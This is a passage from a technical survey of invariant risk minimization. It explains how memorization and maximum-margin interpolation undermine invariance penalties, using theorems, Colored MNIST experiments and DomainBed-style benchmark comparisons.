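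Finding the maximum margin is equivalent to finding the shortest $w$ that gives every example a score $y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$ of at least 1. A classifier can memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which raises the example's score. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so this barely affects any other prediction. If each noise vector has squared length $s$, raising one score by $c$ adds $c^2/s$ to the squared length of the weights.

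Suppose there are 3,000 examples, the spurious feature is exactly 1 or $-1$, and the noise in the core feature has variance 1. If the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 30 examples, a classifier that gives it a weight of 1 satisfies all the others at once. Each of the 30 exceptions has a score of $-1$ and needs 2 more, which costs $4/s$, or $120/s$ in total. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize part of the data in every group, because noise leaves many scores below 1. Even with the best weight, this costs about $0.46/s$ per example, or almost $1{,}400/s$ in total. The spurious feature remains cheaper with 300 exceptions, at $1{,}200/s$. (These totals leave out the weights on the two features themselves, which add little when there are many examples.)

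Sagawa and colleagues summarize this as a bias toward memorizing fewer examples. This bias hurts on Colored MNIST, where the color network has fewer exceptions to memorize than the digit network. The theorem by Sagawa and colleagues covers classifiers that mix the spurious and core features. It assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, a very precise spurious feature and a noisy core feature. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In the same kind of problem without noise features, a model trained with extra weight on the minority has a worst-group error below one quarter.

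Their experiments show the effect in less extreme data. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few men are blond. The researchers gave the rare groups more weight in the loss and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wide networks with zero training error exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. The extra weight did not prevent this, and in the linear analysis it does not affect the maximum-margin limit, just as $\lambda_1$ does not in Claim 1. Discarding most of the majority examples worked better because it reduces the weight norm needed to use the core feature. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

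The scale of a feature can have the same effect as the number of exceptions. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a similar linear model in which the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly but the spurious feature is larger. Without example-specific noise, ERM first learns the spurious feature and then moves to the core feature, because it has no other way to fit the exceptions. With such noise, it memorizes the exceptions and does not move to the core feature. They prove that its prediction on a new example then follows the spurious feature with probability approaching 1.

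However, networks can learn shortcuts without memorizing the training data. Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that ERM depends on the shortcut even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly and the model is not overparameterized. Shortcuts can also have causes other than the maximum margin. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) points out that networks trained with squared error also learn shortcuts, although that loss does not keep pushing margins higher.

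Rescaling the data may help if scale is the problem. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) transform the data so that every direction in which they vary has the same variance before fitting the maximum-margin classifier. They derive the limiting weights for a model like that of Bayat and colleagues when noise features outnumber examples. For a spurious feature five times as large as the core feature and 90% reliable in training, with little noise in either, the formulas give a core weight of 0.97 and a spurious weight of 0.004. After allowing for scale, the spurious feature's influence is about 2% of the core feature's. The choice among perfect fits can therefore greatly affect how much a classifier relies on a spurious feature, which raises the question of whether some interpolating algorithm could be reliably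 invariant.

### A theorem about all interpolating rules

The main theorem of *Malign Overfitting* gives a partly negative answer. It uses a model with two training environments, in which the label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and the input is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular vectors in $d$ dimensions, with lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. Only the coefficient $\theta_e$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, differs between environments. If $x$ is an X-ray image and $y$ a diagnosis, $\mu_c$ could be the visible sign of the disease and $\mu_s$ a mark from the scanner. A coefficient of 1 means the mark appears with the disease, 0 means it is unrelated to the disease, and $-1$ means it appears with healthy patients.

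The *robust error* of a classifier is its error in the worst environment, over all coefficients from $-1$ to $1$. For a linear classifier, the error at coefficient $\theta$ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w \cdot \mu_s$ is at least as large as a positive $w \cdot \mu_c$, some $\theta$ makes the numerator zero and the classifier no better than a coin toss. A low robust error therefore requires $w$ to be much better aligned with the core signal than with the spurious one.

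The *normalized margin* is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, divided by $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is roughly the length of an input. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of examples in the two environments, both above 65, and let $N$ be their sum. The theorem sets $\theta_1 = 1$ and requires

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}.$$

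For any such $\gamma$ and any target error $\epsilon > 0$, there are values of $r_c$, $r_s$, $\sigma$ and $d > N$ for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage algorithm, which uses separate data to impose invariance, learns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
- **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of $y_i x_i$ over all training examples separates the data with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
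- **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data and that separates them with normalized margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least $1/2$.

The negative statement applies to every learning rule, including rules that use each example's environment label. The positive statement also requires the environments to differ, because if the coefficients are equal across environments, it is impossible to tell from the data which direction is spurious.

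### The proof in outline

Set $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so that each noise vector has a length of about 1, and scale the classifier to length 1. Any linear classifier then has the form

$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i + w_\perp,$$

where $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to every training example.

The part $w_\perp$ hardly matters, because the training data contain no information about the directions of the remaining parts of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ within the $d - N$ dimensions that the examples do not span. Whatever $w_\perp$ an algorithm returns, its inner product with $\mu_c$ is therefore only about $r_c/\sqrt{d-N}$, and the same reasoning applies to $\mu_s$.

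The rest of the classifier is a weighted sum of training examples. In high dimensions their noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the theorem assumes both signals are weak, so the score of example $i$ is approximately its coefficient $\beta_i$. A classifier that separates the data with margin $\gamma$ therefore needs coefficients of about $\gamma$ or more on the examples. But each example from the first environment also contains a copy of $\mu_s$, so fitting it adds some of the spurious direction to the classifier.

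Take the case $\theta_2 = 0$, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Then

$$w\cdot\mu_s \approx r_s^2\, B_1, \qquad w\cdot\mu_c \approx r_c^2\,(B_1 + B_2).$$

The margin requirement makes $B_1$ at least about $N_1\gamma$. An algorithm can dilute the spurious part by raising $B_2$, because the second environment's examples contain the core direction but not the spurious one. However, $w$ has length 1, so the squares of the coefficients sum to at most about 1, and $B_2$ cannot exceed about $\sqrt{N_2}$. Hence

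$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)}.$$

If the right-hand side is at least 1, the robust error is at least $1/2$. The full proof replaces these approximations with bounds that hold with high probability, and finds the smallest possible $B_1$ by Lagrange duality, a standard method for problems with constraints. The resulting condition is

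$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2} \;\ge\; C\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}\right),$$

and the proof shows that $C = 32$ is enough.

An algorithm that does not have to separate the data can give the first environment's examples zero or even negative coefficients and cancel the spurious direction.

### The conditions in numbers

With 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second, the largest margin that the theorem allows is $1/(4\sqrt{900}) = 1/120$. At this margin $N_1\gamma$ is about 6.7, so $\theta_2$ must exceed $-6.7/\sqrt{28{,}800}$, or about $-0.04$. The squared signal ratio $r_s^2/r_c^2$ must be at least $C$ times $1 + 10/6.7 = 2.5$. Other choices with 900 examples in total are more demanding:

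| Examples in the two environments | Margin $\gamma$ | $\theta_2$ must exceed | Squared signal ratio | The same with $C = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 100 | 1/120 | −0.039 | 2.5 $C$ | 80 |
| 450 and 450 | 1/120 | −0.010 | 6.7 $C$ | 213 |
| 800 and 100 | 1/1,200 | −0.004 | 16 $C$ | 512 |

Under the limit on $\theta_2$, the spurious correlation can be absent from the second environment but only slightly reversed. A reversed correlation would let an algorithm cancel $\mu_s$ while still fitting every example. Wald and colleagues note that the limit disappears when the second environment is far smaller than the first. With 66 examples in the second environment, the first would need about 304,000.

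A squared ratio of 80 means the spurious signal is about nine times as long as the core signal. The proof also requires a very large dimension and that both signals be very weak compared with the noise. With the proof's constants, the example of 800 and 100 would require trillions of dimensions. These constants are probably far from the best possible, since interpolating methods also fail in the paper's simulations, which use a squared ratio of 4 and far fewer dimensions.

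### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds even though invariant interpolating classifiers exist in its setting. One is $\mu_c$, which separates the training data with high probability and ignores the spurious direction. Another, with a good margin, is the average of $y_i x_i$ after removing the spurious component from every example. But finding either one requires knowing $\mu_c$ or $\mu_s$, and the data do not reliably distinguish the invariant classifier from others that fit with a similar or larger margin.

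The theorem needs the directions to be random because, if $\mu_c$ were fixed, an algorithm that always returned $\mu_c$ would succeed without looking at the data. The theorem therefore applies to an algorithm with no prior knowledge of which directions are likely to be invariant. Real learners sometimes have such knowledge, for example from an architecture that treats shifted images alike or from deliberately recolored training images. Wald and colleagues do not analyze such methods.

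The margin condition requires more than interpolation. In the example with 800 and 100 examples, suppose $\theta_2 = 0$. Averaging $y_i x_i$ over the second environment alone gives a classifier that contains $\mu_c$ and, apart from noise, no $\mu_s$. With as many dimensions as the proof requires, this classifier labels all 900 training examples correctly and has a robust error close to zero. The theorem does not apply to it because its normalized margin is only about two millionths, far below 1/120. So an algorithm can fit every example and still be invariant in the theorem's setting, as long as its margin is small enough.

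Wald and colleagues write that their result "essentially precludes any interpolating learning rule from being consistently invariant". This is right for rules with a guaranteed margin, because for every positive margin $\gamma$, however small, there are problems on which all rules with that margin fail. These problems depend on $\gamma$, though, and no single problem causes failure at every positive margin. Claim 1 connects the theorem to IRMv1. In the limit, IRMv1 reaches the largest available margin, which is above $1/(4\sqrt N)$ in this setting, so the theorem applies to it.

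The margin condition also excludes models that interpolate by adding special cases for the training points they would otherwise get wrong, which is why Wald and colleagues introduced it. With unlimited capacity, any classifier can interpolate this way. The digit network that memorizes its flipped labels is one of these models, so the theorem does not rule it out.

With whitening, the classifier of Holstege and colleagues interpolates and is still nearly invariant. This does not contradict the theorem, because its proof covers only weaker signals. In their simulations, which have 1,000 examples, the squared length of the core signal is 1/400 of that of the noise. At that sample size, the proof covers only ratios below 1/64,000. When the core signal is strong enough, an algorithm can recover it and memorize only what is left over.

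### Nonlinear networks and other kinds of shift

Wald and colleagues expected their result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but left this to future work. The closest later theorem concerns a different training setup. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of $1$s and $-1$s. The label depends on whether the first two entries are equal, which no linear function can detect. The third entry is a shortcut that usually equals the label.

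Training first strengthens the shortcut exponentially. Once the network classifies the majority of examples, where the shortcut works, with a large margin, the losses and gradients on those examples become small, and the network hardly learns the true rule. If the share of exceptions shrinks fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 on those where it fails. This happens with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn the rule without the shortcut.

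But every training step uses new examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorize. The result therefore supports the idea that training reaches simple shortcuts first, but it does not extend the theorem about interpolation. It also depends on exceptions being very rare. When their share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while keeping the shortcut.

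For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorization of minority examples to a small set of neurons. Interfering with those neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the minority groups but barely affected the majority. This is consistent with a network that applies a spurious rule to most examples and stores the exceptions separately.

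Some results suggest that overparameterization can help, or at least do no harm, when the data distribution shifts. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its findings with those of Wald and colleagues and of Sagawa and colleagues. It studies a nonlinear model with random features that fits noisy training data exactly. As the sample grows, the model's error on new data from the training distribution approaches the best possible, but a constant amount of extra error remains after the inputs shift. Adding parameters or averaging several independently trained models reduces this extra error. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that overfitting in linear models can remain harmless after a shift if the new inputs stay close to the few directions in which the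 training inputs mainly vary.

These results do not contradict the negative ones, because the positive results assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. Hao and colleagues give the example of predicting men's weight from their height in a country where men are taller. Only the inputs change, so there is no spurious feature whose correlation with the label could reverse. More parameters can help with that kind of shift but still do harm when the model has learned a correlation that fails in the new environment.

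## Controlled experiments on vanishing penalties

The penalty can be near zero both when a network ignores color and when it follows color but has memorized the exceptions. To tell these cases apart, Lin and colleagues tracked the penalty during training alongside a direct measure of how much the network relies on color.

### The non-invariant indicator

Write each test input as a pair $(x^{\text{inv}}, x^{s})$ of an invariant and a spurious part, such as a digit and its color, and let $\bar x^{s}$ be the other color. The *non-invariant indicator* of a model $f$ is

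$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_i^{\text{inv}}, x_i^{s}\big) \ne f\big(x_i^{\text{inv}}, \bar x_i^{s}\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the share of test images whose predicted class changes when only the color is switched. It is 0% for a digit reader and 100% for a color reader.

The indicator needs no labels, but the experimenter must be able to switch the spurious feature, which is easy for colored digits and hard for X-rays. The indicator also misses cases where color changes the predicted probability but not the predicted class.

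### Tracking the penalty during training

Lin and colleagues first trained three-layer networks by ERM on 10,000 and 20,000 Colored MNIST images, with 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer. They computed the REx penalty throughout but did not add it to the loss. The penalty and the indicator both started low, because an untrained network hardly responds to color, and rose as the network learned color. When the network began to learn the digits too, the indicator fell somewhat and leveled off at 60–70%, while the penalty kept falling to about zero. With the IRMv1 penalty and 5,000 or 10,000 images, the indicator stayed at 70–80%.

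The penalty had no influence on these runs, so it fell as a by-product of ordinary training. It also vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer images, as expected if memorization is the cause. Lin and colleagues plotted the penalty and the indicator but not the training loss, so these two trends are the main evidence for that explanation.

They then applied the penalties starting at step 200 of 1,500. The IRMv1, REx and InvRat penalties all decayed to zero again, but the indicators ended at 20–40%. The penalties had therefore reduced the networks' reliance on color without eliminating it. This is compatible with the proof, since a penalty can still influence training before the network fits the training data perfectly.

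### Less data

The clearest results come from shrinking the training set while keeping the network the same. The table gives Lin and colleagues' test accuracies on Colored MNIST, in percent, for a network with 390 units per hidden layer. The *oracle* is a network trained by ERM on data without the spurious feature.

| Training images | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | InvRat | REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
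| 50,000 | 72.45 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 66.35 | 69.12 |
| 40,000 | 71.61 | 11.03 | 65.25 | 66.61 | 69.10 |
| 30,000 | 70.19 | 11.08 | 63.46 | 61.05 | 66.94 |
| 20,000 | 69.45 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 57.25 | 63.35 |
| 15,000 | 68.11 | 16.22 | 49.51 | 50.04 | 56.50 |
| 10,000 | 66.99 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 34.28 | 43.17 |
| 5,000 | 64.15 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 25.42 | 32.55 |

IRMv1 leads ERM by almost 57 percentage points with 50,000 images but by only 5 points with 5,000, where REx still leads ERM by 11.5. Digits are harder to learn from fewer images, but this explains little of IRMv1's decline, since the oracle loses only 8 points while IRMv1 loses 41. ERM improves as data become scarce, perhaps because the exceptions it memorizes interfere with its color rule.

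### Partial memorization can be enough

These networks did not fit their training data perfectly. IRMv1 reached 86.39% training accuracy with 10,000 images, so the proof about zero-loss models does not strictly apply to it. But a network can bring the penalties to zero by memorizing far less than the full training set.

Suppose each environment has 5,000 images, and color disagrees with the label on 1,000 of them in the first environment and 500 in the second. A network that follows color but memorizes the labels of 500 of those 1,000 images is right on 90% of the images in each environment. If it also assigns 90% probability to its answer on every image, its confidence matches its accuracy and its loss is 0.325 in both environments. The REx and IRMv1 penalties are then zero, and so is InvRat's if the environment-specific classifiers see only the network's output.

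This network has memorized 5% of its training images. Its total loss is 0.65, compared with about 1.125 for the digit reader, so its objective is better at every penalty weight. The example shows only that such solutions exist, but it makes the results at 86% training accuracy less surprising. When Lin and colleagues removed weight decay, which discourages large weights, training accuracy rose to 95.21% and test accuracy fell to 21.84%.

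### Wider networks

Zhou and colleagues varied the width of similar networks. Their test accuracies on Colored MNIST, in percent, were:

| Width | Oracle, 20,000 images | ERM, 20,000 | IRMv1, 20,000 | REx, 20,000 | IRMv1, 50,000 | REx, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.89 | 23.50 | 55.62 | 51.90 | 59.80 | 58.38 |
| 160 | 67.26 | 25.56 | 62.42 | 62.51 | 68.50 | 68.75 |
| 256 | 68.96 | 24.32 | 53.62 | 62.57 | 66.09 | 69.46 |
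| 390 | 69.97 | 25.38 | 47.28 | 56.09 | 63.24 | 68.84 |
| 512 | 70.31 | 24.76 | 45.73 | 52.08 | 61.86 | 62.38 |
| 640 | 71.62 | 24.83 | 36.80 | 47.43 | 60.21 | 59.11 |

With 20,000 images, IRMv1 loses more than 25 points between widths 160 and 640, while the oracle gains 4. With 50,000 images, IRMv1 loses only 8 points over the same range. Extra width is therefore much more harmful when there are fewer images to fit, as expected if memorization causes the drop.

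Memorization does not explain the first row. The narrowest networks have the least capacity to memorize, yet IRMv1 and REx do worse at width 64 than at width 160 with either amount of data. The oracle does almost as well at width 64 as at width 160, so these networks are large enough to recognize the digits. Zhou and colleagues note that small networks are harder to train and can get stuck in poor solutions, and a heavy penalty may make this worse.

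The number of parameters does not predict where the decline begins, either. Even the narrowest network has about 29,000 weights, more than the 20,000 images in the smaller training set. What a network memorizes also depends on how it is trained and for how long.

Zhou and colleagues reported training accuracies as well for Full Colored MNIST, a version with ten classes. Color agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test, and 20% of the labels are noisy. With 50,000 images, the accuracies in percent were:

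| Width | ERM, training | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | REx, training | REx, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.41 | 77.04 | 56.36 | 72.87 | 46.08 |
| 160 | 85.21 | 78.15 | 63.36 | 66.54 | 55.59 |
| 256 | 85.61 | 80.54 | 64.97 | 76.18 | 60.22 |
| 390 | 86.31 | 83.46 | 60.62 | 79.74 | 62.83 |
| 512 | 86.70 | 86.33 | 59.75 | 83.42 | 64.18 |
| 640 | 86.94 | 89.75 | 57.51 | 85.93 | 60.96 |

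IRMv1's training accuracy rises with every increase in width, but its test accuracy peaks at width 256 and then falls. REx's test accuracy peaks at width 512. At width 640, IRMv1 fits the training data more closely than ERM does. This is more consistent with the calculation that IRMv1's penalty rewards a closer fit once a network is confident enough. It is hard to explain if the penalty merely stops working, since IRMv1 should then resemble ERM. In the same calculation, REx's penalty does not reward a closer fit, and REx's training accuracy stays below ERM's.

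Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the features still contained color information. They took the IRMv1 network of width 640, trained on 50,000 Colored MNIST images, and trained a second small network to predict an image's color from its representation. The second network was right on 89.2% of test images, compared with 50% for guessing. The representation had therefore kept color information that IRM is meant to remove, although this does not show that the classifier used it.

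A more recent experiment suggests that network size matters less when data are plentiful. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, trained two networks with IRMv1 on 50,000 Colored MNIST images. A three-layer network with about 0.3 million parameters scored 65.7% at test, and ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, scored 64.7%. This difference is within the variation between runs. They selected models using data from the test environment, which may have hidden some of the harm from memorization.

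Yoshida and Slavakis also recorded the penalty over the last 50 epochs of the ResNet-18 runs. IRMv1's penalty approached zero, while two modified versions of the method kept a higher penalty and did better, at 66.8% and 68.1%. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that a lower penalty need not mean a better model. But the plots compare the penalty with test performance, not training loss, so they do not show how much of the penalty's fall was due to memorization.

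### Simulations with linear models

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald and colleagues simulated the two-environment model of their theorem. The spurious signal was twice as long as the core signal. It was fully present in the first environment (800 examples) and absent from the second (100 examples). They trained linear classifiers with ERM, IRMv1, REx, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to environments with higher losses. They repeated everything with 15 random draws of the signals and the training set.

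In low dimensions, where the classifiers could not fit all the examples, the five invariance methods had clearly higher robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond about 100 dimensions, the classifiers began to fit the training data perfectly, and the methods' robust accuracy approached ERM's as the dimension grew further. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM, as the result on its maximum-margin limit suggests.

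The results for MMD and CORAL need a different explanation, because their penalties don't necessarily vanish at zero training loss. Their decline fits the theorem about margins, which applies to any penalty.

Wald and colleagues also changed the noise level as the dimension grew, to stay in the range where overfitting does little harm on new data from the training distribution. The simulations therefore do not isolate the effect of dimension. Comparing the methods at a given dimension is still fair, since they all had the same data.

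A second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a fixed image network, with a penalty meant to equalize the rate of missed positives across the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the difference in this rate as long as the classifier could not fit all the training images. With about 1,000 features or more, the classifier fitted them all and the penalty stopped working.

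### Noise in the penalty

Invariance methods can also fail on small samples when memorization is impossible. Lin and colleagues showed this, though they presented the result as further evidence of overfitting. They generated data with two causes of the label and two effects of it, and fitted a linear model to all four features. The noise in the effects differed between the two training environments and was much larger at test. The mean squared errors at test were:

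| Training examples | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | InvRat | REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 28.40 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 5.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 27.22 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 8.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 30.32 | 8.76 | 9.03 | 15.40 |
| 500 | 1.02 | 28.66 | 13.75 | 13.66 | 15.12 |

The pattern resembles the one on Colored MNIST, but a linear model with four features cannot fit 500 noisy labels exactly. The training losses stay well above zero, so the penalties have not vanished. Chance differences between the two samples have made the penalties unreliable.

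A short calculation shows how large this effect is. The oracle's error suggests that the noise $u$ in the label has variance 1. The invariant predictor's output $f$ is the sum of the two causes, which then has variance 2. With squared error, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is $-2$ times the average of $f u$. This is zero with unlimited data, but in a sample of $n_e$ examples its square averages

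$$\frac{4 \cdot 2 \cdot 1}{n_e} = \frac{8}{n_e}.$$

If the environments share 500 examples equally, the invariant predictor receives a penalty of 0.032 per environment by chance. ERM's solution, which relies mostly on the effects, has a penalty of about 0.047 per environment with unlimited data. The chance penalty is thus two thirds as large as ERM's with 500 examples, but only about a fifteenth as large with 5,000.

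The same comparison has a very different result on Colored MNIST. With 5,000 images, the digit reader's squared gradient averages about 0.00009 per environment by chance, while the color reader's is about 0.0075, some 80 times as large, so sampling noise alone would almost never make the color reader look better. IRMv1's collapse to 26.19% therefore requires a network flexible enough to fit individual images, which makes memorization the more convincing explanation here.

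IRMv1 also fails when the training environments are too similar. Yoshida and Slavakis fitted a linear model with ten weights, five on causes and five on effects, to 1,000 examples from each of two environments. The model was again unable to memorize the data. The correct weight on each cause is 1. As they made the environments more alike, IRMv1's mean squared error in the weights on the causes rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then to 1.42, which is worse than the error of 1 from giving the causes no weight. The choice of penalty weight may have contributed, because they chose between 1 and 10 using validation data from the training environments, where relying on the effects improves predictions.

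In the main text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, where both memorization and sampling noise were limited, even a small difference between environments was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding a shortcut. Adding more label noise made ERM rely more on the shortcut but had little effect on IRMv1. Noisy labels are thus not enough to make the penalty fail if the model cannot memorize them.

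The method also worked with less data. Grunenwald and colleagues classified short biographies by profession, with gender as the shortcut and 25% label noise. Each training environment had at least 1,000 biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised the average test accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. They suggest fully fine-tuned language models, which have far more capacity to memorize, for future work.

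## Whether memorization explains ties with ordinary training on larger benchmarks

On realistic image collections, invariance methods usually do no better than ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute IRM's failures on deep networks mainly to overfitting. Memorization is a convincing explanation on Colored MNIST, but a tie on a larger benchmark could have several causes. The argument about vanishing penalties applies directly only if the training loss was close to zero.

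### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions. They tested ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets. In each run they kept one environment for testing and trained on the others. For every method and test environment they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

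Two of the datasets consist of altered MNIST digits, and the experiments on them used a small network. The other five contain photographs and, in some cases, drawings. PACS, for example, has four environments: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. The experiments on these five datasets used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that had already been trained on the ImageNet photographs and was then trained further.

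Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 runs. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The averages cover all seven datasets, and each Colored MNIST figure is an average over three test environments.

| Basis for choosing a run | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
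| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. In the first row, IRM's average is one point below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet, the largest dataset, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%.

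These results are test accuracies, so the length of training is the best clue to how closely the networks fitted their training data. With the default batch size, one pass over the training images takes about 2,400 steps on DomainNet and about 60 on PACS. The sample code for adding a new dataset sets 2,500 steps. If the main runs were about that long, a network saw each DomainNet image about once and each PACS image about 40 times. Memorization is therefore plausible on PACS but unlikely on DomainNet, where IRM did worst relative to ERM.

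Colored MNIST is the only one of the datasets with deliberately added label noise. On the others, a network that used only invariant features could also fit nearly all the training data, and ERM may already have found a fairly good solution.

CORAL and MMD also tied with ERM, averaging 67.2% and 66.8% in the setting where ERM averaged 67.0%. Their penalties compare features across environments and can stay positive at zero training loss, so a vanishing penalty does not explain these two ties. It could still explain IRM's tie, but a cause common to all three methods would be simpler.

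### Deep networks on data with a reversed shortcut

A large network does not always bring IRMv1 down to ERM's level. Lin, Lian and Zhang (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models*, tested this on images that each combine a small photograph from CIFAR with an MNIST digit. The label depends on the photograph, apart from 10% label noise, and the digit is a shortcut. With two training environments, the digit agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one and 80% in the other. With four, the rates were 99.9%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At test the rate was 10%. They used ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, and obtained these test accuracies in percent:

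| Method | ResNet-18, two environments | ResNet-50, two | ResNet-18, four | ResNet-50, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| REx | 52.5 | 51.1 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| InvRat-EB | 77.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 36.8 |
| InvRat-EC | 75.8 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 |

The two-environment results for IRMv1 look like the effect of memorization. The deeper network loses 27.5 points, although its results vary widely between runs (an average of 43.3% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points). With four environments, however, it loses less than 2 points.

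InvRat-EC, one of two versions of InvRat in the study, does better on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18. Its penalty would also be zero at a perfect fit. The sample command for the experiment trains for 100 passes over the data, which is plenty of time to memorize them. So either these networks did not fit their data perfectly, or the penalty influenced training early enough to matter. Either way, a network's capacity to memorize is not enough to predict a tie.

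Later experiments with ResNet-18 allow a comparison across datasets. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, trained it for 200 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.1, settings typical of training from scratch. They tested every model in several environments and recorded both its average accuracy and the gap between its best and worst environment:

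| Dataset | ERM, average | IRMv1, average | ERM, gap | IRMv1, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-Object | 41.1 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 85.5 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 14.3 | 15.0 |

IRMv1 beats ERM by more than 20 points on the first two datasets, which have artificial shortcuts, and roughly ties with it on the other three. The network is the same throughout, and the amounts of data are not very different. CIFAR has 10,000 training images of birds and planes, the two classes in CIFAR-MNIST, and PACS has 9,991 images in total. If ResNet-18 could memorize PACS in 200 passes, it could probably memorize much of CIFAR-MNIST too.

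The ties may also have arisen because ERM relied less on shortcuts outside the artificial datasets, leaving IRMv1 less to correct. ERM's accuracy changes by more than 85 points across environments on the artificial datasets, but by only 11 to 14 points on the others. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize a smile and the shortcut was hair color, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut widely at test and ERM's accuracy still changed little, so ERM cannot have relied on it heavily. IRMv1 did not correct the reliance that remained, since its gap on CelebA is almost as large as ERM's.

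In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis found the same contrast. On a colored version of FashionMNIST, which contains clothing images, ERM scored 28.4% and IRMv1 scored 74.3%. Their respective scores were 76.7% and 75.5% on PACS, and 57.7% and 58.4% on VLCS. Yoshida and Slavakis, too, used ResNet-18, and trained it on PACS and VLCS for 200 passes.

### Shifts that do not reverse the shortcut

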